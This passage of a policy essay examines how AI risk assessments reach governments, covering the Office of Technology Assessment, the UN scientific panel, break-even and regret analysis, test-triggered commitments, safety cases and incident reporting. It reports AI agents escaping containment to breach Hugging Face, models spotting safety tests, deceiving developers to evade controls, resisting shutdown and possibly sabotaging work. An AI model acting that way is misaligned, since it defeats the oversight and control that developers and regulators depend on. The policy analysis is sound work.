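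Most of the officials believed what they were saying. The inquiry, as quoted in The Independent, found that they thought the risk remote but "did not trust the public to adopt as sanguine an attitude". They had some reason to worry, since a food scare could ruin farmers over a danger that might not exist. But their approach worked only if the scientists' best guess was right.

Some of the fault lay with the advice, because even a minister who read the whole report would not have learned of one possible danger. According to Farmers Weekly's *BSE*, the inquiry criticised the working party for failing to point out the possible danger from cattle incubating the disease. These animals looked healthy, no test could detect them, and they went into the food supply.

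American officials had treated the reactor safety study similarly. They remembered the comparison with meteorites but forgot the error bars. In both cases the reassuring part was short enough to repeat, and the qualification was in a separate sentence. If an AI panel thinks a danger is unlikely but severe, it can state the probability, the harm and the conditions in one sentence, so that it is harder to quote only part of the finding.

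### The Office of Technology Assessment

Governments can stop using good advice even when officials understand and like it. The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on subjects such as energy, medicine and weapons. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, supervised it. The office produced about 750 reports, which set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending one.

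The work of the US Office of Technology Assessment had visible effects. In 1983 the office found little scientific basis for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. Supporters also credited the office with saving hundreds of millions of dollars on a computer purchase for the Social Security system, many times its annual budget of about $20 million.

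Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut Congress's own spending, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995. Critics complained that its studies often took a year or two and arrived after the vote they were meant to inform. They thought Congress could get the same advice from its research service, its auditors or the National Academies. Some conservatives also considered the office biased, partly because it had doubted in the 1980s that President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles would work.

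The office had defenders in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican who had run the glassmaker Corning, argued that Congress was cutting off its source of unbiased knowledge about technology just as it needed more. Others said the office did not duplicate the work of auditors, because auditors look at how programmes have performed and the office looked at technologies that did not have programmes yet.

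The complaint about speed was fair, but Congress could have asked for shorter reports. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote a history of the office, thinks neutrality protected it for years by making it useful to committees under either party. Neutrality helped less in 1995, when the office needed members who would fight for it. Many members valued its work, but few would lose votes by closing it, and doing so was a convenient way for Congress to show that it was cutting its own budget first.

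Congress later rebuilt some of this capacity inside its audit office. Bengio's series relies on Britain for its secretariat, so it faces the same risk no matter how highly officials think of it.

### What governments have done with the AI reports

Governments often mention the AI reports, but there is much less evidence that the reports have changed decisions. Ministers at the 2024 Seoul summit referred to the interim International AI Safety Report in their joint statement, but the same series of summits had commissioned it. The Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises the findings and names Liming Zhu as the country's representative on the advisory panel. The page shows that a department read the report and thought others should, but not that the report changed any rules.

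In 2025, Singapore's government hosted a conference where researchers drew up a list of research priorities and named the report's first edition as their starting point. The priorities are not binding, but they may affect which projects get funded.

The clearest link between an assessment and legislation is in California. The state's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models refers to the principles of an expert group that the governor convened, and that group's report cited the International AI Safety Report. So the assessment reached people who influenced the law. But it was one source among many, and the group could have found most of the underlying studies without it.

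In Europe, the report's influence is harder to trace because Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI while his team was writing the report's first edition. Where the two documents agree, the drafters may have taken the idea from the report, from Bengio in a meeting, or from research they already knew.

On 21 September 2026, the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, and 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister led the effort behind the declaration, according to dpa-AFX. The brief probably had little effect on the declaration's wording unless the drafters had seen it in advance, because diplomats usually agree on such texts before leaders arrive. Both documents may have been responses to the summer's incidents.

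Guterres responded to the brief that day with a statement of support. He urged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel's work, and noted a call for states to explore a new international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. He had proposed the panel's members and the UN hosts it, so his support is weak evidence that national governments found the brief persuasive. Better evidence would be an official identifying a draft policy that changed after someone read the brief.

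The United States backed the first full International AI Safety Report but not the 2026 edition, and it voted against the UN panel's membership. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Neither body has any power to control AI, but an administration that expects their assessments to lead to international rules has a reason not to support them. The administration's position does not stop other American officials from reading the reports, as California's use of the first edition shows.

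### One report, several messages

Officials and panel members drew quite different conclusions from the UN panel's preliminary report on the day it appeared. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), Guterres told governments "Do not wait" and added that "We can no longer say we did not know". But the panel had left important questions open, and it is not allowed to prescribe policy. Acting now may still be right, but Guterres presented it as a lesson from the report when it is a judgment about how much risk to accept.

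The other speakers each stressed something else. UN News' *'The science is here'* reports that Bengio spoke about deceptive behaviour by AI and catastrophic harm. His co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, said risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high". Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, talked mostly about inequality and how AI's benefits go to places that already have skills, data and institutions.

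The report covers all of these subjects, so each speaker could claim to represent it. But "too high" depends on how much risk a person will tolerate, and evidence alone can't settle that. Gill also called the findings "independently verified", although the panel had described no outside review before publication.

The emphasis shifted again in September. According to The Straits Times, Ressa complained that people treated AI as either certain doom or nothing much, when the truth was "far more nuanced". She was speaking after a former Anthropic employee had claimed that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by 2030. Bengio warned that "someone else can also shout very loudly". Both were reacting to a wave of alarming statements, and their own remarks in July had added to the alarm.

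Governments also add their own conclusions to assessments. The Australian page correctly states that the International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. A few lines later, it says that uncertainty about AI's progress "highlights a further need" for developers and policymakers to adopt risk management practices. Few would disagree with this recommendation, but it is the department's, and a hurried reader could easily attribute it to the scientists. Panels can't prevent this, but they can publish a short list of questions their findings do not settle. Speakers who go beyond the text can also say they are giving their own view.

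### Who gains most?

The British government can test advanced models through its AI Security Institute, and the American government has its own testers. An international assessment mostly gives them a second opinion. Most countries have no such institute and no company that builds a leading model. Without a free international report, their officials would rely on sales presentations, the press and whatever larger countries choose to share, so they have the most to learn from one.

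Suppose a health ministry in one of these countries is considering a chatbot for rural clinics, and the company shows it high scores on medical exam questions in English. If the ministry has read in an assessment that test scores often overstate practical help, it would know to ask for a trial with its own nurses, in the local language, before signing. Such a trial could save money or lives, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

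The same ministry could do much less with a finding that the newest models can tell when they are being tested for safety. It cannot change how an American company trains its models, and it may be too small a customer to demand answers. These countries therefore gain most from findings about buying and using AI, while findings about how AI is built are most useful to the few governments that regulate developers or test their models.

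Even the practical findings are useful only if a government has people who can apply them. UN News reports that closing the gaps the panel identified will take sustained investment in countries' ability to "shape, evaluate and deploy AI". A ministry with nobody to run a trial would probably gain more from a few trained evaluators, perhaps shared with neighbouring countries, than from another chapter in an assessment.

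## What advice can be given before the mechanism is understood?

Officials who understand a report on AI still have to decide what to do, often before anyone can explain why a model misbehaves. Expert disagreement makes this harder, but sometimes the best decision is the same whichever expert is right.

### How likely does the harm have to be?

A measure is worth taking if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent an AI accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the accident has more than a one in 1,000 chance of happening without the rule.

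Suppose one group of experts puts that chance at 0.4 per cent and another at 3 per cent, which is about as far apart as superforecasters and AI experts are on the risk of extinction.

| Cost of the measure | Cost divided by loss | Camp at 0.4% | Camp at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| $10 billion | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| $50 billion | 5% | Don't act | Don't act |

The camps disagree about the risk in every row, but their disagreement changes the decision only for the $10 billion measure. A panel that spent a year trying to reconcile them would help a government decide on that measure, but would not change the decisions on the other two.

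A minister can estimate the value of that year's work. Suppose she thinks each camp is equally likely to be right, which makes the average probability 1.7 per cent. Taking the $10 billion measure at once prevents $17 billion of expected damage, a net gain of $7 billion. If she could first find out which camp was right, she would take the measure only if the figure was 3 per cent. She would then gain $20 billion half the time and nothing otherwise, or $10 billion on average. Settling the dispute is therefore worth up to $3 billion. It is worth nothing for the $1 billion measure, because she would take that measure whichever camp was right.

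A measure that stops only one such accident in ten is justified only if the probability of an accident is ten times as high. The $1 billion rule would then have a threshold of 1 per cent, and the camps would disagree about that rule too. Whether a safeguard works can therefore matter as much as how likely a catastrophe is, and researchers can usually get evidence about the safeguard sooner.

An assessment body could start from the measures governments are considering, work out how probable a harm must be for each measure to be worthwhile, and check whether its experts' estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. It would need economists to estimate what people would lose under each measure, such as a year's use of a medical tool whose release is delayed.

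The calculation doesn't work for the most extreme harms. Some people would count human extinction as so large a loss that the ratio is almost zero. Nearly any measure then passes, including two that contradict each other. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, the size of the loss is a reason against restrictions.

### How much proof should a government want?

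Researchers also disagree about how good the evidence has to be before a government acts. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Narayanan and 18 others argue that scientific understanding should inform rules on AI, and that the rules should help produce evidence faster. The case for tying rules to evidence is that a rule based on speculation may target the wrong models or the wrong danger, and may be hard to repeal once companies and officials have organised their work around it.

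Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is irreplaceable but warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New dangers have the least evidence, and companies hold much of the data that could reveal them. Casper and his colleagues also point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. One of the works they cite is *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*, from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

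The comparison with tobacco shows how an industry can exploit a demand for proof, but not that the danger from AI is real. By 1965, tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, whereas the evidence on the most extreme AI risks is limited.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want governments to make developers disclose more, to track harm after release and to protect outside researchers who test models. Bommasani's side also accepts evidence gathered before anyone is harmed. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written for the state's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) count modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence, and observe that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm.

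Disagreement remains over what to do about expensive rules when the evidence is poor. The break-even calculation suggests that the standard of proof should vary with the rule. A government needs much less evidence to require developers to report accidents than to forbid them to train a model, because a reporting rule costs little and is easy to withdraw if it proves pointless.

### The precautionary principle

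The best-known rule for acting without proof is in the declaration governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This wording rules out one excuse for delay but does not oblige anyone to act. Stronger versions require precautions whenever an activity might cause harm, or put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out.

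Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. A country that rejects nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, and if a regulator keeps a doubtful drug off the market, patients may die without it. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook the rest. A regulator applying the principle to AI could block a hospital model because it might give dangerous advice, but the same reasoning would require allowing the model because patients might otherwise go undiagnosed.

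Defenders of the precautionary principle have replied by narrowing it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would apply it only when nobody has reliable probabilities, one option could end in disaster, and people would lose little they care about by choosing the safer one. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires it to be applied consistently, so that if a faint possibility of harm is enough to justify a precaution, an equally faint possibility that the precaution will do similar harm counts against it. Sunstein himself has since accepted that avoiding the worst outcome can be a sensible rule when probabilities are unknown.

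Narrowed in this way, the principle clearly supports cheap measures, but its support for a long halt in AI development is much weaker, because some people think a halt would itself lead to disaster, for instance by letting a hostile state take the lead.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI invoked the principle in its September brief on the Hugging Face break-in. According to *联合国：不必等风险完全厘清，各国应提前管控AI智能体* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the panel described loss of control as just the kind of risk the principle is meant for, because the harm could be catastrophic and irreversible and science has not established how likely it is. The panel also thought the world need not wait for a full explanation of such incidents before adopting stronger safeguards. Its press release does not mention the principle, but the panel states there that it does not treat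 uncertainty about severe loss of control as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

That last point is sound, but the science supports little beyond it. The precautionary principle does not tell a government which safeguards are cost-effective or how plausible a danger has to be before it counts. Without some minimum plausibility, any imagined disaster would qualify. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports only "weak plausibility" for most components of loss of control. It concludes that governments should pay for more research, and that doing so would not be precautionary overreach. Governments already set different minimums. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its work, while its American counterpart concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

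### Measures that suit several futures

A government that doesn't know which future is coming can look for measures that would work reasonably well in any of them, such as basic security for AI agents. The UN panel is most worried about how developers train agents, while Tucker and colleagues blame the Hugging Face break-in on how a company behaved. Both views support cutting test systems off from the internet, giving agents fewer passwords and watching what they do. A regulator could require these measures without deciding which view is right.

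Lu and Bengio (2026), both members of the UN panel, propose a more elaborate approach in *AI Safety*. They would combine a system that supervises the model with controls on the agent's tools and access, independent verification, and monitoring while the agent runs. Their example of a supervisor is Scientist AI, a project of Bengio's own organisation, LawZero.

Analysts can compare such measures by their "regret", which is how much more a measure costs in total in a given future than the best choice for that future. The invented figures below are in billions of dollars and include both the cost of the measure and the damage it fails to prevent.

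| | Agents follow instructions | Agents misbehave, but basic security stops them | Agents get round basic security |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Basic security | 1 | 1 | 401 |
| Stop developing agents | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If a panel considers only the futures in which basic security is enough, basic security is the safest choice. Its largest regret is 1, compared with 50 for stopping development and 99 for doing nothing. If the panel also considers the future in which agents get around basic security, the largest regret for basic security rises to 351. Stopping development then becomes the safest choice, because its largest regret is still 50.

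With this method, experts argue about which futures to list instead of how probable each one is, and one extreme entry can decide the result. Worried experts will want to include that entry over sceptics' objections. A panel can at least show the result with and without it. The panel should also explain how it chose the list, since the ozone modellers of the early 1980s left out the reactions that mattered most.

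### Commitments that depend on test results

Experts who disagree about how AI will develop may still agree on how to respond to a particular development. A developer or government can therefore commit in advance to taking a specific step if a test gives a certain result.

In the example of the $10 billion measure, suppose the accident can happen only with models that can copy themselves to other computers and resist shutdown, and that a test can detect this ability. The sceptical camp puts the chance that developers will build such a model at 10 per cent, and the worried camp puts it at 60 per cent. Dividing each camp's overall probability of the accident by these figures gives its probability of the accident if such a model is built, which is 4 per cent (0.4 ÷ 10) for the sceptics and 5 per cent (3 ÷ 60) for the worried camp. Both are well above the 1 per cent threshold, so the two camps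 can agree today to take the measure if the test detects the ability in a model. The sceptics think they will probably never have to pay for it.

Real sceptics may be harder to persuade. Participants in the 2023 project on AI risk expected that a test of almost exactly this ability would narrow the gap between the two sides only slightly. But a trigger can work without the two sides agreeing on the risk, as long as both would put it above the threshold once they saw the result.

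Anthropic acted on a commitment of this kind in May 2025. It had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people who have basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Its tests could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, so it released the model with those safeguards.

Companies write most of these commitments themselves and can rewrite them. When OpenAI revised its safety policy in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is understandable from a company's point of view, but the commitment may weaken just when several developers have dangerous models. A law, or an agreement with built-in reviews like the Montreal Protocol's, would be harder to abandon.

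The test may also miss the ability, and even if it detects it, someone still has to notice the result and respond in time. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran two exercises in 2025 in which participants had to respond to an emergency at an AI laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a warning scale for loss of control, from normal operation at Level 0 to a fundamental compromise of control at Level 5. Such a scale commits governments or companies to act only if they attach an action to each level.

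### Making developers show that a model is safe

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require them from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why the system will not fail, so gaps in knowledge count against approval and the regulator does not have to find out how a failure might happen.

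How much an AI developer must understand about its model depends on the argument it makes in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several. The developer may argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, which capability tests can support, or that its controls would stop the model if it tried to cause one. If the model is too capable for either argument, the developer may have to show that the model can be trusted not to try, which would require knowledge of the model's internals that nobody yet has. Safety cases therefore get harder to write as models become more capable, as a cautious regulator would want.

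In October 2025 Anthropic published a report, much like a safety case, on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work in ways that could later lead to disaster. Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion, though not with all of the reasoning.

The developer chooses which arguments and evidence to present, and a long document can look more convincing than it is. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

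A regulator also has to say how much proof is enough. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will almost never do something catastrophic, so a safety case that required such proof would amount to a ban. Accepting a few hundred clean test runs, on the other hand, would make the safety case a formality. Business Standard's *Why United Nations wants stronger global oversight as AI evolves rapidly* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed compulsory tests and independent audits, with governments able to block models that fail. His company could afford these tests and audits more easily than a small rival, which is a reason to examine the details but not to reject the idea.

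### Measures that produce evidence

Some measures are worth taking mainly for the information they would provide. Incident reporting is the standard example. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Governments can adopt such a rule without knowing why models misbehave, and the reports may help researchers find out.

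What governments learn from incident reports depends on how the law defines an incident. California's law counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury, so that clause doesn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt. Another clause, on models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, might apply, but that could be disputed. A rule meant to produce evidence should include near misses because they are much more common than disasters.

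Voluntary records can also be inaccurate. In July 2026 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, added the break-in to its public incident monitor. The entry, *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is based on press coverage and includes a summary written by an AI system. It describes a single agent, but investigators later found that about 1,200 had worked together. An analyst who relied on the entry would have missed one of the most important facts about the case.

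Companies may also withhold a report that could lead to a lawsuit. American aviation deals with this by sparing pilots most penalties for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a system that NASA runs. A similar rule for AI would conflict with holding developers liable, as Tucker and colleagues want. A government could bar the use of the report in court but still let victims sue on other evidence.

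A government can also use evidence-gathering as a reason never to decide, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell fear. It can guard against this by setting a date for its decision and stating beforehand which findings would change that decision.

### Can a panel that may not recommend offer any of this?

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". How much that rules out depends on what counts as a recommendation. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the policy scholar Roger Pielke distinguishes several roles for experts. A science arbiter answers officials' factual questions, such as whether a model can copy itself. An honest broker sets out a government's options and their likely consequences, so that people with different values can choose among them. An issue advocate argues for one option.

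Pielke thinks arbitration is enough when people want the same thing and the science is fairly certain. Neither is true of the most disputed questions about AI. A panel that only answered factual questions would often have to reply that nobody knows. The panel would help a minister more by laying out options, which its mandate allows. It did this in its September brief when it reviewed how other industries deal with failures.

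Before the mechanism is understood, a panel can say how likely a harm must be for a measure to be worthwhile, and leave governments to judge whether it is that likely. It can also say which test result would show that a model has a dangerous ability, and leave them to decide how to respond. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), written before the panel existed, suggested that one of the panel's working groups provide "possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk". Governments may want such thresholds because there has been a call, noted by Guterres, for an institution that would convene states when models cross them, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

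The panel can also describe what evidence a safety case would need and say whether any developer has it. Scientists have no special authority on whether developers should carry the burden of proof, because that is a question about who ought to bear the consequences of uncertainty.

The panel has sometimes crossed this line. According to Business Standard, its preliminary report argues for a move towards independent, standardised assessment of AI models by third parties. That is a recommendation, though a reasonable one, and so is the remark that the world need not wait before adopting stronger safeguards. Pielke uses the term "stealth issue advocacy" for advice that promotes a policy while claiming only to report the science, and he thinks it damages trust in scientists more than open advocacy does. Lu and Bengio avoided this problem in their own paper, subtitled *Not Optional, Not Later*,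 by arguing for a policy under their own names.

Even a list of options can favour one of them if the others are obviously bad. A panel can reduce this danger by including the option of doing nothing and at least one option that most of its members dislike, and by giving the likely cost of every option.
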